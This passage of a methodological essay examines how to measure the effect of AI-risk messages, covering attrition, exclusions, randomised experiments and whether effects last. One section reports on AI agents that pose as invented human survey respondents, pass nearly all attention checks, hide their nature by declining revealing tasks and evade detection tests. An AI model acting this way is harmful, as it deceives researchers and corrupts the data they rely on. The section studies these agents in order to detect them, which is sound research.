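When a text has no effect, researchers need to know whether people understood the argument and rejected it or never took it in. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood, but it is easy to say yes. Hou and colleagues gave a short test after each article. The test should cover the argument, not incidental details. For the campaign group's article, a good question would offer four reasons why companies might lose control of AI and ask which one the author gives. Readers of the lighthouse article need a test of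 similar difficulty. Researchers may later exclude people who fail, and if one group's test were harder, that group would lose more people.

Testing participants on the article straight after they read it catches them before they forget, but it also makes the treatment group review the argument before the post-test, which ordinary readers don't do. If the test comes after the main outcome question, it can't influence the answer, and participants will have forgotten little of a short article by then.

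A study may be unable to detect a change in opinion even if participants understood the text. Researchers can check this by giving a third group a text that has already shifted similar people's answers to the same question, as Hou and colleagues tried to do with their packet on catastrophe. If the known text shifts answers and the new one does not, the new one is probably less persuasive. If neither does, the problem may be the questions, the participants or the size of the study, and researchers learn little about the new argument.

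With 1,000 participants, the campaign group could give 400 people its own article, 400 the control text and 200 the known text. With the same spread and correlation as before, the standard error for its own article would rise only from 0.95 to 1.06 points. The known text should not be too powerful, because a study that detects a ten-point shift may still miss a two-point one. For the same reason, the group should also publish the confidence interval around any result near zero. In Field's survey, a comparison of two readings on the statement about overstated risks, without adjustment for the pretest, would have had an interval of about 0.7 points either way. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have been consistent with an argument that moved most of its readers halfway from "agree" to "neutral".

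## Who takes part, who drops out and which answers can be trusted?

Researchers seldom end up analysing answers from exactly the people they set out to study. Some people never sign up, others leave halfway, and the researchers may exclude a few more for not paying attention. In an online survey, software may have written some of the answers. Any of these problems can move an average even if nobody changes their mind. Several of them arose in Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, and their paper gives enough detail to judge how much most of them matter.

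### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

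Attendees could scan a code to answer an anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. The first questionnaire drew 129 answers and the second 113, and 89 people completed both. These are their results:

| Answers of the 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence in that estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
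| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

On the probability question, 29 people went up, six went down and 54 stayed where they were.

Kestin and Soares did well to repeat their questions word for word, take two of them from earlier surveys, match each person's two answers and publish a long list of limitations. But their seven answer ranges were coarse, and they counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points. Some people must have made larger changes, of two ranges or more, because the average rose by 6.4 points, and it could have risen by at most 5.8 if everyone who changed had moved by a single range.

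They also report that the data favour an uneven split between rises and falls over an even one by 3,734 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because the uneven split was chosen after seeing the data, to fit them as closely as possible. If every possible split gets equal weight in advance, the ratio falls to about 590 to 1, which still leaves little doubt that answers rose.

Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and he had a book to promote. Readers cannot know whether he and Kestin would have published a survey that found no change. The paper mentions no preregistered plan, which would have reduced this concern. But borrowing the questions gave them less room to choose a flattering wording.

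### An audience that chose to come

The organisers publicised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, and the people who came were willing to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the statement on global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

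The 56.9% is therefore not an estimate of what the public would think after hearing Soares. The 6.4-point change may not carry over to the public either, and it is hard to say whether it would be too high or too low. People who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, but they may also have heard it before, leaving less room for the talk to change their views. The event also had no control group.

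The priority question was also close to its ceiling, with 93% agreeing before the talk. The rise to 96% is a difference of two people. But strong agreement rose from 65 people to 76, so at least 11 of the 24 people who could still move to the top answer did so, which is nearly half. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 93% and 96% that the talk changed people's beliefs but not their priorities. A more demanding statement, such as that governments should halt the development of superintelligence, would have left more room for change.

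The size of the change varied with how much people said they already knew:

| Familiarity, as reported after the talk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and went up. Kestin and Soares tentatively call the last row an "expert reversal" and suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. But only two people moved, and if each was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down one time in four.

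The evidence that the talk failed to alarm the experts is stronger than the evidence that it reassured them. If familiarity made no difference, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that the 29 people whose answers went up included none of the ten experts. Even this evidence may be misleading, because experts whom Soares persuaded may have rated their earlier knowledge lower afterwards and so not been counted as experts.

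Asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this, but it might have influenced how people listened. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off for randomised experiments in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*. They prove that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from either order even which of two subgroups responds more strongly to a treatment. They also consider a design that randomises whether people get the question before or after the treatment. But at Harvard, people had already answered two questions about extinction before the talk, so a third about what they had read could hardly have alerted them much further.

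### People who leave

Of the Harvard attendees who answered a questionnaire, 40 completed only the first and 24 only the second. Attrition, the loss of participants between the start and the end of a study, can raise an average by itself. Suppose 120 people come to a talk about AI risk. Nobody changes their mind, but 40 of the sceptics get bored and leave before the second questionnaire:

| | Before the talk | After the talk |
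|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, who all answer 10% | 60 people | 20 people |
| Worried people, who all answer 50% | 60 people | 60 people |
| Average answer | 30% | 40% |

The talk appears to have raised P(doom) by ten points. Matching each person's answers before and after, as Kestin and Soares did, removes this error. The 80 people who answered twice averaged 40% both times, so matching correctly gives an average change of zero. A show of hands before and after a debate can't remove the error because it doesn't record how each person answered.

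Matching does not show how the talk affected the people who left. If the 40 Harvard attendees who skipped the second questionnaire did not change their estimates at all, the average rise among all 129 who answered the first was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise completely, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average. That seems unlikely, since many of them probably just wanted to get home. Kestin and Soares could provide some evidence by publishing those 40 people's first answers. If the 40 started out much more sceptical than the others, it would be more likely that disagreement drove them away.

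In a randomised experiment, attrition is most dangerous when one text drives away more people, or different people, than the other. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, discuss several remedies, including extreme value bounds, which are the largest and smallest effects that the missing answers could produce. Suppose 200 people start the AI article in the lighthouse study, ten give up, and the other 190 average 22%. The whole group's average would be 20.9% if all ten had answered 0%, and 25.9% if all ten had answered 100%. The lighthouse group averages 17%, so the effect is between 3.9 and 8.9 points. Losing one person in 20 from one group has created five points of uncertainty, as much as the effect measured among those who finished, before any allowance for chance.

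When many people drop out, such bounds are too wide to be useful. Researchers can then pick a random sample of the dropouts and try hard to get their answers, for example with a phone call and a gift card. If nearly everyone in the sample replies, researchers can use their answers to estimate how the other dropouts would have answered.

### People whom researchers remove

Many researchers exclude participants who fail a question about the text, because someone who didn't read an article can't show whether it persuades. But if the question comes after the article, the article may influence who passes, and then the remaining groups would no longer be alike.

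Suppose each group in the lighthouse study includes 40 weak readers, who put the risk at 30%, and 160 strong readers, who put it at 12%. Neither article changes anyone's mind. The test on the AI article is hard and 30 of the weak readers fail it, while everyone passes the easier test on the lighthouse article. After the researchers exclude everyone who failed, the AI group averages 13.1% and the lighthouse group 15.6%, so the AI article appears to have lowered people's estimates of the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

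In an experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, a similar choice reversed the result. They showed participants a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the extra sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

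Participants then placed Eid on a scale from liberal to conservative. Among those who put her within one point of their own position, the sentence about Trump appeared to raise her support by 0.26 points. But this second analysis compared two different kinds of people, because the sentence had made Eid seem more conservative. Those who placed her near themselves were mostly conservatives if they had read the sentence and nearer the centre if they had not.

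Even specialists often make the mistake of dropping people, or adjusting the results, based on something the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found this in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

Hou and colleagues made exclusions of this kind when they dropped people who failed the comprehension test on their packet:

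| Packet | Started | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 200 | 175 |
| Language models, plain wording | 200 | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 200 | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 200 | 190 |
| Doomsday | 100 | 97 |

Readers of the two language-model packets took the same test, but 13 more people failed it after reading the plain version. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the plain wording may have been harder to follow. The recommendation packets came with different questions, and their readers failed about a third as often as readers of the language-model packets.

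These exclusions probably did little to bias the comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell by 0.37 points more among the remaining readers of the recommendation packets than among those of the language-model packets. For the exclusions alone to explain that gap, the excluded people's answers would have had to fall by over three points more than everyone else's. Exclusions could much more easily explain a gap of a few hundredths of a point. They could also have biased the comparison even if pass rates had been equal, because different kinds of people may fail each test.

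The simplest way to avoid the problem is to check attention before random assignment and then keep everyone who was assigned in the analysis. This measures the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being *given* the article whether or not people read it. Campaign groups often want this figure because many of the people they send the article to will only skim it. To estimate the effect on people who did read it, researchers can divide the average effect by the share who read it. If that share is 80%, an average effect of five points becomes 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 points per reader, provided the article had no effect on the other 20%.

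### Answers written by AI

Organisers can see that participants in a lecture hall are human. Most experiments on AI-risk messages, however, recruit online, where some answers now come from AI. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that this can happen in very different ways. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a question, or give a survey link to an AI agent, which is software that can operate a web page by itself. An agent could also have its own panel account and take surveys with no human involvement, but this is much harder to arrange.

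*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) caused alarm in the field. Westwood built an AI agent that takes on an invented person's age, education, income and politics, keeps a record of its earlier answers and makes plausible spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also declined nearly all the tasks that are too hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, where completing the task would have given it away. Running the agent cost about five cents per survey, and Westwood estimated that a typical survey pays participants $1.50.

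Westwood's most worrying result for persuasion experiments is about demand effects. He gave the agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. The agent usually identified the hypothesis. It supported an attack in 57% of trials when the country was not a democracy and in 23% when it was, a gap of 34 points, compared with nine points when Mummolo and Peterson ran the same experiment on people. The agent may have been conforming to the hypothesis, as Westwood believes, or the underlying model may have learned about this line of research in training. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent's answers exaggerated the effect by only three points.

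Westwood showed what an agent can do, not how many agents take surveys. The best independent estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five tests that most reliably told them apart. One examined typing patterns, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. They then ran the survey on seven online panels:

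| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Most panels had about 100 to 200 participants, so small differences between panels mean little. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate for people tested in person. Mechanical Turk, which academics long favoured because it was cheap, was clearly the worst. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

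Panel companies report much lower figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific paid for the study, and one of its employees led it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood declined to take part and objected that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the tool detects agents built differently.

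The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch a person who pastes in text from a chatbot, while Prolific's tool looked for software taking the whole survey. People seem to use chatbots fairly often when they have to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. People have less to gain from a chatbot when they only need to pick a number for P(doom).

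Odd answers are also poor evidence of AI. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because of its unusual response times, but acknowledged in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that such signs were insufficient evidence. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by CloudResearch, another panel company, into Mechanical Turk accounts that gave poor answers. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of the account holders used the Indian English name instead of the American one, and video interviews confirmed that such accounts belonged to real people. When the Prolific team put actual chatbots through its survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures of quality. Removing only careless answers may therefore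 exclude real people while leaving AI agents in the data.

### How agents would bias a before-and-after study

Suppose a share *a* of the participants in the lighthouse study are agents. The estimated effect of the AI article is then:

estimated effect = (1 − *a*) × effect on people + *a* × effect on agents

An agent with a record of its earlier answers may simply repeat its pretest answer, in which case its effect is zero and it dilutes the result. It may instead work out that the article is supposed to alarm people and raise its answer. If the true effect on people is five points, and agents react either not at all or as strongly as Westwood's did in the experiment on attacking a democracy, the estimates are:

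| Share of agents | Agents repeat their answer | Agents raise it by 34 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 6% | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 41% | 3.0 points | 16.9 points |

A control group does not remove this bias. Agents that read the alarming article have an obvious hypothesis to confirm, while agents that read about lighthouses do not, so the two groups' errors do not cancel. When agents repeat their earlier answers, they also strengthen the correlation between pretest and post-test, which shrinks the standard error and makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

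On a good panel, AI agents answering in place of people should distort the results only modestly. Hou and colleagues recruited on Prolific between January and May 2026, and their Doomsday packet lowered ratings of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points. If six of the packet's 97 readers had been AI agents, and each had lowered its rating by two points, they would account for 0.12 points of that drop.

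Questions about AI may be especially vulnerable to unreliable answers. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and responses that failed their tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for the rest. Some of that gap may come from people who use chatbots and see nothing wrong with it. Whatever the cause, the failed responses made participants on Mechanical Turk look significantly more tolerant than people tested in person. After the researchers removed those responses, the difference was no longer significant.

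Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a panel that verifies identities and by using several detection tests. They should also change the tests from study to study. One expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance built an agent that the tests never detected, although using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. Like attention checks, the tests should come before random assignment. If researchers flag people by how they type an answer about the article, they exclude participants for something the article could have influenced. They can avoid this by including a typed question on an unrelated subject in the pretest.

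## How large are the changes in randomised studies, and do they last?

Several teams have randomly assigned thousands of people to read different messages about AI, which removes many of the doubts about smaller surveys. The messages changed answers to closely related questions by up to about one step on the answer scale, and changed views on policy less. Few researchers checked later whether the changes had lasted.

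### Extinction headlines and present harms

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments to test the "distraction hypothesis", the critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

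The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, each rise was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a respectable effect for five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in June and found a rise of 0.31 points. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.61, so this result is much less certain than those on the five-point scale.

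The question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone could give a high answer because they believed AI could wipe out humanity, without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the February experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They summarise their result as increased concern about catastrophic risks, but the estimates in the article's main text are for capability. People who read the headlines may have learned that a catastrophe is possible without coming to think it likely.

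For the distraction hypothesis, the important question is how the existential headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
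| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

Only one of the seven estimates suggests a distraction effect. In May, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less. The June estimate has a confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May. The two estimates differ more than chance would usually explain, perhaps because half of the May participants were British, or because each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement while the June participants rated every statement. The experiments therefore give good evidence against a large distraction effect on people's ratings, though a small one remains possible.

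Ratings may also be a poor measure of distraction, because someone can rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Rankings force people to choose. The earlier experiments included rankings and a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text gives no results for either. Rankings would also show only readers' priorities, and critics worry at least as much about those of editors, funders and politicians.

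Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. This suggests that the impact question did not work as intended, since few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. Participants may have found the existential outcomes too implausible to imagine, or may have taken "significant" to mean deserving attention now.

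### A whole article instead of headlines

An American experiment from May 2024 used longer texts and found larger effects. About 3,000 people from an online panel read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, while the two treatment groups went on to a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, policing and education. Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7:

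| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |
| Science solves problems more than it creates new ones | No significant change | −0.22 |
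| Federal regulation of AI is important | No significant change | +0.21 |

The article on risks had its largest effect, 0.80, on the outcome closest to its text. The questions covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, which the article also discussed, so part of the effect may reflect memory of what people had just read. Support for regulation rose by a quarter as much, with a confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.37. The researchers also asked about support for developing AI further, but the published estimates and p-values for that question are identical to those for benefits and risks, which may be a copying error.

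The groups may also not be comparable, because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, and the control group had no such page. The control group ended with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the treatment groups. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, the treatment groups lost over a third of their members, probably the least patient ones.

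Such losses can't explain the main result. For the losses alone to produce a fall of 0.80, the people who left the risk group would have had to be about 2.4 points more positive about AI than those who stayed. The same rule also applied to readers of the article on benefits, whose answers moved the other way. The losses could more easily explain the rise in support for regulation. They could produce all of it if hasty readers' support were 0.6 points lower than that of patient readers.

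The article on risks was mainly about everyday harms such as surveillance and mistakes by machines, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of arguments that AI could cause extinction. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues had tested a single sentence warning, among other things, that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read no message. A full article probably persuades more than a sentence, but these two experiments can't establish that, since they also differed in their arguments, questions and year.

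In the American experiment, the two articles moved readers' views of AI's impact in opposite directions. The two groups ended up 1.2 points apart, although neither differed from the control group by more than 0.8 points. Comparing two alarming texts usually gives a far smaller difference. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the effect of stories about individual victims was 0.06 points larger than that of statistical stories.

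Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) compared risk and progress framings of AI in two preregistered experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information, and those who read about progress trusted AI more than those who read about risk. This comparison can't show whether the progress article raised trust or the risk article lowered it. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot instead, and the framing seemed to have only an indirect effect, by reducing fear. Bilandzic and Bürger describe the effects as modest.

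In another experiment, on AI's environmental impact, negative messages increased support for regulation and positive ones reduced it. Attributing the message to a scientist instead of a journalist made hardly any difference. This is some evidence against the Existential Risk Observatory's suggestion that people respond mainly to sources they trust, although participants may have trusted both.

### From concern to action

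Social Change Lab's preregistered trial of March 2026, with 3,467 British adults, ranked AI harms by how willing people were to act after reading about them. The scores included:

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The most effective harm scores exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The index can't simply run from 0 for the least effective harm to 100 for the most effective, because extinction came last and still scored 14. Zero may stand for the control group, in which case the extinction text raised willingness by about a seventh as much as the environmental text. Or the index may average several measures, with extinction at or near the bottom on most of them.

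On any of these readings, the index doesn't show how large the effects were. Suppose zero represents the control group and people rated their willingness from 1 to 7. If the environmental text raised willingness by 0.35 points, extinction's score of 14 corresponds to a rise of 0.05. If the environmental text raised it by only 0.07 points, extinction still scores 14, but all the differences in the ranking are too small to matter.

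The uncertainty can be large too. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund planned eight groups per country. If the British trial had eight equal groups, each contained about 430 people. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.10. If the environmental effect was 0.35, the 95% confidence interval around the other scores would extend almost 60 index points either way. The gap between environmental damage and extinction would probably be real, but whether relationships or extinction scored higher could easily be due to chance.

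More than a quarter of participants signed the trial's petition, which shows that many people who have just read about AI will take a small action when asked. It doesn't show which harm moved them, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Groups of 430 are also rather small for comparing signing rates. With a signing rate of 26%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of three percentage points, so the true difference would have to be about eight points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

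Issues may rank differently on concern and on willingness to act. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), research by Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern and is therefore the most likely to prompt protest. But when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, environmental harms came first. If both results come from the same trial, the inference from concern to protest is wrong. Similarly, people often name job losses first in surveys about AI, but job losses scored only 58 on the index.

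In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues propose three reasons why the extinction message did so badly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they don't see themselves in the story. In Social Change Lab's data, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now or that threaten others they feel responsible for. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not randomly assign anger. People who already resented a data centre near their home might have been both angrier and more willing to sign, whichever message they read.

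The ranking may also depend on the news. Social Change Lab noticed that participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers during the peak week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to create sexualised images of others. A control group does not correct for a scandal that makes one text more persuasive than it would have been a month earlier.

A later trial by the same organisation gives better evidence on how effects on attitudes and action differ, though it was about the right to protest. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to one of five kinds of message or an unrelated control text. They wrote more than 30 texts for each kind, so one badly written text would have little effect on the result. All five kinds made attitudes to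 protest rights more positive, and three made people more willing to act. Messages showing that protest works had the smallest effect on attitudes, but they were the only kind to increase the share of people who clicked through to sign a petition or contact their member of parliament, which rose by two percentage points.

The two-point rise is less certain than it appears. With six equal groups of about 580, it would be statistically significant only if no more than about 2% of the control group clicked the link. The messages may have doubled a very small click rate, and the confidence interval for the rise would run from about zero to four points. Ostarek and colleagues calculate that a two-point rise among a million people would mean 20,000 more taking a first step. That assumes the million would read the text as attentively as paid participants and find the link directly below it.

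Their result suggests another explanation for extinction's low score. People may accept that AI could kill everyone but see nothing they can do about it, whereas residents who oppose a data centre know which council to write to. An experiment could test this by adding examples of successful campaigns to half the extinction texts. If helplessness is the obstacle, the examples should increase signatures more for extinction than for harms people already think they can influence.

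Supporters of the low ranking sometimes cite events outside the survey. One campaigner contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania. These cases differ in the action as well as the cause, and marching through a city takes far more effort than signing a petition. A fair comparison would involve asking similar people to do the same thing for each cause.

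### Longer arguments

Most of these texts took a few minutes to read, and people who are deeply sceptical about AI risk may need much more than that to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, ran a far longer exchange in 2023 and published it the following year. For eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, read, discussed and worked together. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

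| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and almost all of the movement came from the concerned group. In odds, however, the two groups moved by similar proportions, with the concerned group's odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. The gap in log odds shrank by only about 8%. By either measure, most of the disagreement remained after two months of argument.

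The participants also looked for events in the next few years that would settle the dispute. They expected one of the most useful events they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. If they expected so little from new evidence, it is less surprising that discussing existing evidence changed few minds. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term and about how quickly the world tends to change.

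This study was not randomised, and with 11 people per side, one changed answer can move the median. It also doesn't show that long arguments fail to persuade ordinary readers, because experts have usually heard the main arguments before. None of the self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimates either.

Better evidence on longer exchanges comes from political persuasion. In experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model changed political attitudes about 40 to 50% more than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. A conversation is longer, but the model also answers each person's objections, and that may matter more than length. The audience at the Harvard event raised its estimates by 6.4 points, and readers of AI Impacts' short arguments raised theirs by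 1.3. This comparison can't separate the effects of length and of answering objections either, because the Harvard audience had chosen to come and heard a live debate.

### What remains after days or weeks

Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't mention a follow-up survey, and the American experiment with mock news articles measured opinions straight after people read them. The same is true of AI Impacts' polls and the Harvard survey. A campaign needs the effect to last at least until someone votes, writes to a politician or argues with a friend.

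King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment on opinions about AI by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv. They randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Being managed by an algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing, welfare and education.

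Reading expert commentary changed people's views on using AI to make decisions, and the change was still measurable days later. Workers who began as sceptics became more supportive after reading that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent, while reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support. The delay makes this stronger evidence of persuasion than an immediate test would, because people had time to forget the exact wording and had less reason to connect the questions with the text.

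King's College London presents this as showing that information changed opinions more than experience did, but the commentary was closer to the subject of the questions. It was about AI's effects on society, whereas the work experience was about being managed by software. Someone can dislike being managed by software and still want AI to check welfare claims. The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so it shows that some of the change lasted for days but not what share of it did.

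Two large studies of conversations with AI models found different results on how much of the change lasts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a model that argued against it. Participants' belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36 to 42% of the original change in political attitudes remained after a month.

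If 40% of a five-point effect remains after a month, two points are left. What happens next depends on the shape of the decline. With a constant rate of decay, the effect after *t* days is:

effect(*t*) = effect(0) × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which the effect halves. A fall to 40% in 30 days gives a half-life of about 23 days, and after six months only 0.02 points would remain. But perhaps three of the five points vanished within a week because people forgot the text, and the other two belong to readers who had really changed their minds. Then two points might still be there after six months. A single follow-up can't distinguish these cases.

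Small follow-ups can also mislead. In the lighthouse study, covariate adjustment gave a standard error of 1.3 points when the correlation between pretest and post-test was 0.8. If the correlation falls to 0.6 after a month, the standard error rises to about 1.8, even if nobody drops out. An estimated effect of two points would then have a confidence interval from about −1.5 to 5.5. The campaign group might announce that the effect had disappeared, although its data would also be compatible with no decay. Detecting an effect of two points as reliably as one of five takes more than six times as many people, even before allowing for dropouts or the weaker correlation.

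Changes in opinion about AI risk may not fade at the same rate as those about conspiracy theories and politics. Costello and colleagues used a model to reply to the particular evidence each person had given for a belief, and someone who has learned that this evidence is false has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. Someone persuaded by an article about AI has accepted an unfamiliar forecast without getting a reply to their objections. On familiar political issues, friends and parties can pull people back towards their old opinions. Many people have no settled opinion about superintelligence to return to, so a new one could last longer or be easier to forget.

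News about AI can also shrink the measured effect without anyone forgetting the argument. Suppose readers of the AI article are at 22% straight after reading and still at 22% a month later, while alarming news raises the lighthouse group from 17% to 20%. The difference between the groups has fallen from five points to two because the control group heard similar arguments elsewhere, although the readers kept their new opinion. In that case, the article brought people's opinions forward by some weeks, which may matter a great deal to a campaigner just before a vote but very little otherwise.

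Some of the decline may also appear only because the first measurement was too high. If one of the original five points came from participants trying to please the researchers, and that wish fades within days, a later result of four points means that the real persuasion lasted in full. Researchers can check for both problems by reporting each group's average at every measurement as well as the difference between the groups.

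| Randomised study | What it compared | Outcome | Effect | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five existential headlines or none | AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | None reported |
| American mock-news experiment | Article on risks or a bare definition | Importance of federal regulation, 1–7 | +0.21 | None reported |
| Social Change Lab's AI trial | Texts on different AI harms | Willingness to act, relative index | Environment 100, extinction 14 | None reported |
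| Ostarek and colleagues | Messages that protest works or an unrelated text | Clicks to a petition or MP | +2 percentage points | None reported |
| Bilandzic and Bürger | Article on progress or risk | Trust in AI | Higher after progress | None reported |
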